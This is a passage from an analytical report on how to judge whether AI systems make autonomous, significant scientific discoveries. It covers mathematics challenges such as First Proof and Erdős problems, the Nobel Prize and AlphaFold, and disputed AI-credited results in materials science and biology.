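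The alternative is to judge the problem before anyone solves it. In Manifold's prediction market question *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, a conjecture counts as important if it appears in any of three collections, including the Clay Mathematics Institute's. Epoch AI's list, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is more selective. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians, including an editorial board, to sort the problems into tiers of significance.

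Even experts change their minds about which problems are significant, though. In March 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem because it had decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right, and in July it removed another that had turned out not to be notable enough. Both decisions may be sound, but they would be unfair to someone who had already bet on those problems, so a bet should use the list as it stood on a stated date.

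### Autonomy and the First Proof challenge

A discovery is autonomous if the AI produced it without people's help. People can help by choosing the problem, supplying the key idea, or picking the good results from many outputs.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, an attempt to find out what AI can do without an expert's help. They had solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but kept the answers off the internet and released them in encrypted form. AI systems could search the web freely, but because these answers were withheld, a correct answer would show that a system could solve problems, not just look up solutions. People later found a sketch of one solution online, however. The results couldn't be discoveries, because people already knew the answers, and many of the questions were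 only small steps in larger papers.

Anyone could enter, and nobody checked how much help the AI systems got. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth, but later changed its mind. Google DeepMind pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged and filtered the answers with a prompt fixed in advance. Aletheia answered only six of the ten questions, and most of the experts consulted on each judged the better of its two attempts correct. Aletheia's score is close to OpenAI's but is much better evidence of autonomy.

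The organisers ran the next round themselves, giving four AI systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no further human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer with errors could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix them and that nobody would need to check the fix. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed.

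Autonomy is harder to judge after the fact. In August 2026 Epoch AI ruled that people, not AI, had solved a mathematical problem about the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and one of the solvers had said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Five weeks later Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It suggested that anyone who needs a simple human-or-AI answer should count these as AI solutions. A bet on whether AI would solve a problem could therefore be settled differently for the same collaboration before and after the change.

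Other tests of autonomy have their own problems:

- One Manifold question, *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?*, at first required that the discovery would "never have occurred" without AI. A trader called this far too extreme, and the author added "on this timescale". Strangers would still have to guess what physicists would have done without AI.
- Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* uses authorship in a leading mathematics journal. But the mathematicians who worked with Aletheia kept it off their papers on principle, even when it had produced all the mathematics, because an author has to be accountable for a paper's contents.

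Tao hedged on several criteria when he announced that AI had solved Erdős problem 728. He wrote that AI had done so "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and "in the spirit of the problem". He also wrote that the solution was new "to the best of our knowledge". These hedges are honest, but people who had bet on the result could argue over each one.

### A graded scale of autonomy

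Feng and colleagues grade autonomy as H (primarily human), C (collaboration) or A (essentially autonomous), and significance separately from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They put Aletheia's new Erdős solutions at level A, though mathematicians had to pick the few good answers out of 212. A more useful scale would separate finding an answer from recognising that it is right. The scale below does this by combining Feng and colleagues' levels with those of King and Epoch AI.

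| Grade | What AI does | What people do | Closest published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Searches, calculations and routine steps | Supply the core ideas | H |
| 1 | Supplies some of the core ideas | Supply the others | C, or "human + AI" |
| 2 | Supplies all the core ideas | Choose the problem and pick out the correct answers | A |
| 3 | Also checks its answers, or leaves this to a program | Choose the problem | A |
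| 4 | Also chooses problems within a field | Choose the field | King's level 4 |
| 5 | Also decides which problems matter | Nothing essential | King's level 5 |

The grade should apply to one discovery, not to an AI system as a whole, because a single overall grade can hide differences in autonomy between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes how a team used AI to help build a language model, rates autonomy on a five-level scale. AI reached level 4 for running experiments but only level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

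Nobody has a good test for the top two grades. The organisers of First Proof say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can pose interesting conjectures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI that chose its own problems might choose ones people don't care about. Its results could then be fully autonomous but not significant.

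### A sample question and a borderline case

A bet on a grade 3 discovery might read: "Will an AI system solve a problem on a named list, as the list stood on 1 January 2027, before 1 January 2029?" The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

1. Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement that the list's organisers published in advance.
2. Nobody finds an earlier public solution within a year of the announcement.
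3. Before the AI tried the problem, a panel of mathematicians from outside the AI companies had agreed that a solution would be a major advance.
4. Between giving the AI the problem and receiving its final answer, nobody gives it mathematical ideas or comments on its work. People may choose the problems and decide which results to publish.
5. The developer publishes the full record of the successful attempt and the number of problems the AI tried.

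Suppose a company gives its AI 4,000 different problems, 100 of which are on the list, and lets it try each one once without help. Lean accepts 300 of the proofs. The staff publish the 20 they find most interesting, including one that solves the only listed problem the AI managed to solve. If the other conditions hold, the answer is yes, but small changes to the wording can reverse it.

| Change to the question | Answer |
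|---|---|
| No change | Yes |
| People may not decide which results to publish | No |
| The AI must choose the problem itself | No |
| The AI must solve at least 5% of the listed problems it tries | No, because it solved 1% |
| A journal must name the AI as an author | No, if the journal accepts only human authors |

The first change seems too strict. Lean had already checked which proofs were correct, and the published proof would be just as good if the staff had published all 300. Similarly, a mathematician who publishes only their interesting results has still discovered them.

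If the company had not used Lean and its staff had read thousands of proofs to find the correct ones, the staff would have done a necessary part of the research, and the discovery would be grade 2 instead. If someone removed the first condition to allow informal proofs, the answer would still be yes, because the fourth condition lets people decide which results to publish. The question would need another rule about who checks the proofs.

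### One discovery or a steady rate

A single discovery can show that AI can make discoveries, but not how often it succeeds. In summer 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

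Tao's wiki sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems into categories. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column within months, mostly by finding existing solutions. But the wiki has a similar limitation. It can't provide a success rate, because people tend to report successes and not failures. Counting its rows can also mislead, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) found that entries and different problems have to be counted separately.

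A fixed list solves the problem of unreported failures. Epoch AI chose its 68 Erdős problems in August 2026 and records every solution, whether it comes from people or AI. Within months, 17 of the problems had solutions. But the easiest problems on a list tend to be solved first, so the rate of solutions may fall even if AI isn't getting worse. Measuring a steady rate would require new problems of similar difficulty every year, but Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable ones a year.

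A company can make many discoveries despite a low success rate if it can afford enough attempts. At $2,000 per problem, the imaginary company would spend $8 million on its 4,000 attempts. If every 4,000 attempts produced one major advance, a company that could afford 50 such runs a year would make 50 major advances a year, even though nearly all its attempts at major problems failed.

For PASTA, the number of discoveries per year matters more than the success rate, because Karnofsky's definition is about speeding up science and technology. A single discovery would not be enough, however impressive. Neither would a steady stream of grade 3 discoveries, because people would still have to choose every problem.

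## The Nobel Prize as a yardstick, and the case of AlphaFold

Anyone who bets on an AI discovery needs somebody to judge how much it matters. The Nobel Prize is attractive for this because its committees of specialists already judge the importance of discoveries every year, don't work for AI companies, and make decisions that almost everybody respects. Amodei uses Nobel winners to describe how capable powerful AI would be. Others have proposed winning the prize, or doing the kind of work that wins it, as a goal for AI.

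In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel chemistry committee, says a discovery should be useful, have a large impact and make further understanding possible. None of these criteria is about how the discoverer worked, so anyone who uses the prize to measure AI has to add a condition about autonomy.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, added one. Kitano (2016), in *The Day AI Win the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*, took inspiration from RoboCup, a project to build humanoid robots that can beat the football World Cup champions by 2050. That distant goal had already led to new technologies and companies. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, then set an exact goal for science: to develop AI scientists that can carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a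 Nobel Prize by 2050". He makes two separate demands:

- The AI must do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. One discovery isn't enough.
- It must choose its research topics strategically. It must also explain the value of its discoveries, the reasoning behind them and their consequences for society.

The second demand rules out most systems called AI scientists. Kitano considers even King's robot Adam automated rather than autonomous, because people designed both the problem and the procedure in detail.

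Kitano expects AI to succeed by testing huge numbers of hypotheses without first judging which are important. The value of a discovery often depends on later ones, so a scientist who follows only promising leads may stop too early. The 2026 medicine prize is an example. As Shoba (2026) recounts in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*, Peter Hegemann began studying in the 1980s how a green alga responds to light. About twenty years later, he and Georg Nagel showed that a single algal protein lets charged particles into a cell when light hits it. Neuroscientists now use this to switch nerve cells on and off.

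Kitano answers the objection that brute force wastes effort by noting that AI researchers once said the same about chess. He concedes that chess has a finite number of positions, whereas scientific hypotheses may be endless, and testing them takes time and money. His approach therefore depends on cheap, fast laboratory robots as much as on better AI.

He treats the prize as a symbol. The challenge would be practically complete, he writes, once the Nobel committee was confused about who a potential winner was. He compares this to the case of Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose identity is unknown. This is an odd rule, because it favours developers who hide that their scientist is an AI. A company that openly announced that its AI had found a cure for Alzheimer's disease would not meet it, because there would be no confusion.

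### Could AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that does not depend on a prize committee. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss training an AI only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis says the answer for now is "clearly no". In February 2026 he put the cutoff at 1911 and said that an AI that passed would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In the interview with Manyika he set a stricter standard, wanting several inventions of this kind and a thorough search for weaknesses.

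Everyone already agrees that relativity is significant, so the test doesn't require waiting decades for a verdict. But it works only if the AI has never seen the answer, and disguising the answer isn't enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, and about half the time, no better than chance, when it couldn't. Even with the names hidden, it still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the theory from its algebra.

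The cutoff year also matters. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which became the starting point for general relativity. An AI with a 1910 cutoff could read both, so it would start with a good part of Einstein's work already done.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set a harder version of this test by training a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on this work. When Hla described how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It failed at most other attempts, even with Einstein's elevator thought experiment as a hint, and it often just imitated the phrasing of old books.

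Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931 and calls such models free of contamination by construction. But Zhang reports that this model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents can be misdated, and digitising them can introduce errors.

These failures are weak evidence about the best AI systems. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on. Such a model might fail because it was trained on too little text rather than because it lacks creativity. Models of this kind can go somewhat beyond their training data: after seeing a few examples, some wrote correct short Python programs, even though their training text predates digital computers.

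Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the obstacle is more basic. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and he couldn't have deduced his theory's starting assumptions, because deduction has to begin with assumptions. He needed what philosophers call abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of inventing them. An experiment that Zhang describes lends this view some support. A model trained on many simulated planetary systems produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one. This suggests that a model can predict well without understanding, but a result from one specialised model can't show that all language models are incapable of inventing explanations.

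*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that if AI could rediscover old theories but made no comparable new ones, the difficulty might lie in physics rather than in the AI. The undiscovered theories could be too complex, or impossible to test.

### How AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the closest that AI has come to a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but finding the shape can take years of laboratory work. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many for a computer to try. Over several decades, biologists had worked out structures for about 150,000 of the roughly 200 million known proteins, or fewer than one in a thousand.

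AlphaFold2, the version that entered the 2020 contest, makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. For example, when one loses a positive charge, the other may lose the negative charge that used to attract it.
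2. It looks for known structures of similar proteins to use as a rough guide, though it can work without them.
3. A neural network builds two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for each pair of positions. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to improve the other. It also learns to keep distances consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Another part of the network converts the tables into positions in space. The whole calculation then repeats a few times, starting from this draft.
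5. The system gives each part of the structure a confidence score.

The network learned to do this from the known structures. Its developers adjusted it until its predictions came close to what laboratories had measured.

The contest, CASP, runs every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet made public, so teams can't look up the answers. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

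As with the First Proof questions, people already knew the answers for the CASP proteins. New knowledge came afterwards, when Google DeepMind predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database.

### Who made the discovery?

David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the other half for predicting protein structures.

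People did most of the work before and after the prediction. Biologists had posed the problem about fifty years earlier, and Hassabis first heard of it from a friend when he was a student. He chose it partly because it suited AI, with a huge number of possible answers, enough data to learn from and a clear objective. Structural biologists had produced the data with expensive equipment, and Google DeepMind's staff designed the network. Biologists still have to work out what a predicted shape means for a disease or a drug, and they use the confidence scores to decide which parts of the prediction to trust. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that three million researchers use AlphaFold, according to the transcript in McDowell (2026).

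By contrast, *Editor's view* (2026) presents AlphaFold as the point at which AI, "rather than human scientists", began to uncover truths about nature. This is reasonable if the discovery is the shape of a particular protein, which no person worked out. But the committee rewarded the discovery of a way to predict protein shapes, and people made that discovery.

| Criterion | Does AlphaFold meet it? |
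|---|---|
| Useful, with a large impact (Nordén) | Yes |
| Opens a door to further understanding (Nordén) | Yes, in drug discovery and the study of disease |
| Makes discoveries at scale (Kitano) | Partly: millions of structures, but all answers to one kind of question |
| Does research with high autonomy (Kitano) | No, it does one step |
| Chooses its own topics (Kitano) | No |
| Explains its reasoning and the value of its results (Kitano) | No, it gives only a structure and confidence scores |

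AlphaFold therefore meets the criteria for a prizewinning discovery but not those for an autonomous scientist. It would be at level 1 on King's scale, and it shows that a narrow scientific tool can have Nobel-level effects while being far from PASTA.

### What the prize can't measure

Only living people and organisations can win a Nobel Prize, and at most three people can share one in the sciences. If an AI did every step of a discovery, the prize would have to go to the people who built or ran it, or to nobody. An AI therefore can't become a laureate under the current rules, whatever it achieves, but a bet that work using AI would win a prize might already have paid out in 2024.

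The prize also usually comes long after the discovery. AlphaFold's took four years, which is unusually quick, while Shoba notes that the 2026 science laureates had waited two to four decades. To meet Kitano's deadline, an AI would need to have made its discovery by 2025 if the prize took 25 years, or by 2046 if it took four.

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize. *2026 Nobel Prizes* (Hatton, 2026) lists the fields as medicine, physics, chemistry, literature, peace and, since 1968, economics. This is a serious gap, because some of AI's clearest successes have been in mathematics. The boundaries are a little flexible. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for a mathematical proof about black holes, and the 2024 physics prize went to pioneers of neural networks. But a theorem with no connection to any of the prize fields can't win, however important it is.

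A prize also rewards one achievement rather than a steady rate of discovery. An AI could make hundreds of modest advances a year without winning a prize, and still speed up a whole field and come closer to PASTA than an AI that won once.

No AI-made discovery won a Nobel Prize in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 science prizes went to work on how the immune system restrains itself, quantum effects in electrical circuits, and porous crystals known as metal–organic frameworks. The 2026 science prizes went to work on light-sensitive proteins, the detection of neutrinos from beyond the solar system, and reactions that favor some molecules over others.

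Forecasts of whether and when AI will make a discovery that deserves a Nobel Prize vary widely. In October 2025, Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, told Scientific American that AI could make one "by 2030 at the latest". King was almost certain that AI would become good enough, but didn't know whether this would take 10 years or 50. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati considered it hype to say that AI could do this without human scientists, because AI knows the world only through the data people give it. Hassabis, himself a laureate, thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that AI can't yet do it.

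The prize would be a poor way to settle this disagreement. If Rodriques were right and the committee took as long as it did with the 2026 winners, the award would come between 2050 and 2070.

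## Discoveries credited to AI in the laboratory sciences

Prize committees may take decades to judge the AI discoveries of the 2020s, but chemists and biologists have already checked several of them. Their usual objections are that the result was already known or that nobody has confirmed it outside a computer.

### Google DeepMind's new crystals

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that Google DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. A crystal counts as stable if, according to calculations, it couldn't lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. By Google DeepMind's count, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the new structures, and the rest were predictions.

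In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, new and useful. When they picked ten of the stable crystals at random, each closely matched a known structure.

The main reason is that the calculations handle similar elements badly. In one GNoME compound, for example, terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate positions in the crystal. The two have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The disordered version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. The calculations leave out this mixing because they assume a temperature of absolute zero. As a result, an ordered version of a familiar mixture can be mistaken for a new material.

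Other entries were new but impractical. About 11% of the stable crystals contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that these could count as potential materials.

Ten crystals is a small sample, and a familiar structure made of different elements can still be a new compound. Silicon Republic reported that Google DeepMind stood by its claims. But recent work cited in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports the concern about disorder, suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to it.

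### A robot's 41 compounds

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 predicted compounds it attempted. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A-Lab bases its recipes on published ones, and its robots mix the powders, heat them and X-ray the product. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, A-Lab tries another recipe.

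Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably disordered versions of the target compounds that were already known. Ordered crystals often produce X-ray peaks that disordered ones lack, but these peaks can be too faint to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. A-Lab's software also fitted the patterns badly. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World that its work was at a "completely novice human level".

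Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In the team's later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the compounds were new to A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes out of 57 targets and judged four more inconclusive.

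The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, which mattered most. The A-Lab team and its critics still disagree about what some of the powders contained, partly because the team counts a partly disordered version of a compound as a success. Even the critics found the robotics impressive. A-Lab also had to try many recipes, since only 30% of the 353 it tested produced their targets.

### Thirty-four predictions tested by hand

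In November 2026, physicists Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, and counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. The databases are separate from GNoME but use the same kind of physics calculation, and machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed to run it on millions of candidates.

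The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week and examined all of them with X-rays. Three of the 34 met the standard. All three are at least half platinum, combined with zirconium and silicon, titanium and silicon, or gadolinium and germanium. The gadolinium compound's structure differed from the one listed in the database the team had chosen it from, but matched the one in another database.

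Five more targets formed orderly or nearly orderly compounds that were less clearly new. Chemists had already reported three of these, and the team found the earlier papers only in a later, more thorough search. A 1974 paper had listed the fourth without describing its structure. The fifth had a structure already known for the same three elements in different proportions.

The other 26 failed. Eleven came out as disordered mixtures, eleven separated into several different substances, and the team couldn't fully work out the remaining four. Some of these compounds might still form by a slower method, so the success rate of 9% (3 out of 34) may understate how accurate the predictions were.

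The team could have avoided many of the failures by screening targets with a separate model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's chemical formula alone. The model gave at least 14 of the targets a chance above 50%, and none of those formed the predicted structure. But a low predicted chance of disorder did not guarantee success. One database rated a compound of titanium, platinum and germanium as slightly more stable than its silicon counterpart, and the disorder model gave both about the same chance of disorder. The silicon compound formed, but the attempt to make the germanium one produced platinum and a platinum–germanium compound instead.

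Success rates in other studies vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful team worked only on one family of compounds that chemists understood well. This contrast supports Smit and Garcia's argument in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026) that AI has to be combined with deep chemical insight to turn predictions into real materials. Predictions also need to be checked against the literature. One generative AI model proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen whose disordered form chemists had made in 1971.

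Language models have the same trouble working out how to make the materials they predict. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether they can find insulating materials that would carry heat out of stacked computer chips. All seven models tested found new candidates by calculation, and the best averaged four per run. But only one candidate, found by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible method of synthesis. The company is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

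### Co-Scientist and what was already in print

In biology, the hypotheses credited to Google's Co-Scientist raise the question of how much the system had read beforehand. The best known concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. To get into a new cell, a shell needs a tail, which it takes from a bacterial virus. José Penadés and his colleagues had spent years working out how the same pieces of DNA end up in many different species, and they hadn't yet published the answer when they put the question to Co-Scientist.

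Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, describe comparing an AI hypothesis with a finding the team had already made as a way to test it without waiting decades. Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism the team had found, in which the shells that carry the transferred genes use tails from many kinds of virus and can therefore enter more species.

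Co-Scientist couldn't have copied the answer, which was unpublished, but the researchers helped it a good deal by giving it their own 2023 paper, which showed that the shells take tails from viruses. They thought then that a shell could take a tail only from a virus in the same cell, and later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits". Combining them was useful, and Co-Scientist may have avoided an assumption that had held the researchers back. It wasn't a discovery, though, because the researchers had already found the answer.

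Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, among the proteins that control which genes are active. Gottweis and colleagues described the targets as novel and reported that acting on them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics disputed the novelty, saying in a New Scientist article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2025) that the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic". His objection is to the novelty of the drugs rather than the targets, so both sides could be partly right, but a target is less of a discovery if scientists have already tried drugs that act on it.

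The leukaemia result, in which three of five suggested drugs inhibited cancer cells, is open to a similar objection. Co-Scientist chose from about 2,300 approved drugs, and two of the five, binimetinib and pacritinib, were already used to treat other cancers. It isn't very surprising when a cancer drug harms cancer cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check that can't replace proper preclinical and clinical studies.

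### Other biology results of 2026

The Virtual Biotech, a team of AI agents from Stanford, made its main finding by analysing 55,984 past clinical trials, without any laboratory work. The results, published in *Science*, linked the trials' progress and side effects to how specific each drug's target was to particular cell types. This is a sensible use of AI, because the slow part, running the trials, was already done. However, a pattern in past trials doesn't show that choosing targets this way would make new trials succeed, and Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes its analyses as hypotheses that need further testing.

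The updated robot Eve has the best claim to autonomy, since it both proposes hypotheses about yeast and tests them. Wik calls the results new biological discoveries. Yeast is among the best-understood organisms, so other biologists will have to judge how much these results add. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but calls the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

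In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would start making Co-Scientist available to researchers, after trials on problems that included plant immunity. If those researchers report the suggestions that fail as well as those that succeed, biologists will be able to estimate a success rate instead of collecting examples.

### From cells to patients

FutureHouse's Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and listed drugs that might do this, which people then tested on cells in the laboratory. After analysing the results, Robin proposed ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and the drug worked well in the same test. Researchers had already spent years studying drugs of this class for eye diseases, including macular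 degeneration. The specific proposal may be new, but a result in cells is only weak evidence that ripasudil would save anyone's sight.

Insilico Medicine developed the drug rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. AI helped to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

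This trial is probably the best evidence so far that AI can contribute to a new medicine, but it is still weak evidence that the drug works. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug, and between a loss of 116 and a gain of 76 on the placebo). The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, and the trial results were published more than four years later.

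By a looser definition, the most advanced AI-designed drug is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come just before approval. But drug companies already knew its target well, and its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so AI deserves less of the credit.

### The paper that MIT disowned

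None of these cases shows whether AI raises the rate of discovery across a whole laboratory. For a few months, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to show that it does. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in late 2024, described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

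Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. The paper is no longer evidence that AI raises the rate of discovery, though AI may still raise it by 44% or more in some laboratories.

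### Cheap predictions and slow confirmation

| Result | Novelty | Significance so far | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's crystals | Doubtful for many | A list of candidates | AI only predicted |
| A-Lab's compounds | None, according to Leeman and colleagues | Progress in robotics, not materials | High, within a fixed task |
| The three Florida compounds | New | No known use yet | Low: people chose and made them |
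| Gene transfer in bacteria | The team already knew | A test of AI, not new biology | AI answered a question people set |
| Liver fibrosis targets | Disputed | Tested in lab-grown tissue | AI proposed, people tested |
| Ripasudil for eye disease | New use of a known drug | Tested in cells | AI proposed and analysed, people tested |
| Rentosertib | New drug | Promising in a small trial | AI helped with target and design |
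| Eve's yeast findings | Reported as new | Not yet clear | High, within yeast biology |

The results closest to practical use, such as rentosertib, also involved the most human work after the AI had finished. The most autonomous systems, A-Lab and Eve, worked on narrow tasks where a robot could do the experiments.

Most of these disputes arise because AI can make predictions much faster than laboratories can confirm them. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. Building 310 laboratories would cut that to a year, but somebody would still have to interpret the X-ray patterns, search old papers for each compound and find out whether it was useful. AI can probably take over much of the searching and interpreting, but it can't shorten physical steps such as a week in a furnace or twelve weeks of treatment.

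Making predictions more accurate would therefore help more than making more of them. A laboratory has to try about 11 compounds to get a new one at the Florida team's success rate, but would have to try only one or two at the rate of the team that made 15 out of 16. That improvement would help about as much as having ten times as many furnaces.

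## Discoveries credited to AI in mathematics and theoretical physics

A computer can check most formal proofs within hours, whereas testing a predicted crystal can take a laboratory weeks, so AI's results in mathematics are much less open to doubt than its results in chemistry and biology. Mathematicians argue instead about who deserves the credit, how much AI did alone and how much the results matter.

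### Better constructions and a false alarm

AI's early successes were mathematical constructions, which a computer can score immediately. One example is the cap set that FunSearch found in 2023, using a scoring program written by people.

In 2025 its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved on a 1969 method of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply 2 × 2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles 4 × 4 grids with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows for larger grids because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, it can apply the method at six levels, which takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

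In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of any solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier.

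### New results in early 2026

In February 2026 physicists published a formula for a scattering amplitude, a quantity that gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. According to a passage from their paper, quoted on a Lean community forum (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the key formula and a newer OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked it by hand and showed that it obeys several rules that such amplitudes must satisfy, none of which is obvious from the formula.

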